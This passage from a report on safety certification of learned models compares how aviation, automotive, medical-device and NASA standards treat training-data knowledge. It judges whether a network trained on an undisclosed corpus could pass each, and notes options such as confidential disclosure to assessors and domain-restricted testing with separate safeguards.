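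### Whether an undisclosed corpus could pass

The last column of the table is an inference from these requirements.

| Document | Knowledge of training data | Declared operating domain | Evidence from use | Could an undisclosed corpus pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Yes, including sources and representativeness | Yes | Yes, after approval | Unlikely, unless a monitor and backup provide most of the safety |
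| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, through dataset records | Yes, through the defined inputs | Yes, after release | Only with a strong argument for the missing records |
| ASME V&V 40 | Not a central requirement | Yes, as a context of use | Not required | Uncertain, because it was not designed for learned models |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Affects the credibility score | Yes, as limits on use | Counts towards credibility | Possibly, if decision-makers accept a low score for data |
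| UN method for automated driving | Not the main focus | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the whole vehicle performs well enough |

None of these routes requires the developer to publish its corpus. A developer could show its records to a regulator or an independent assessor in confidence, which would satisfy more of the requirements than a public summary like the one the EU mandates. But a company that downloads a pretrained network usually can't compel the developer to cooperate. Without those records, the company can test the network in the declared domain and restrict it to tasks where a separate safeguard can prevent harm.
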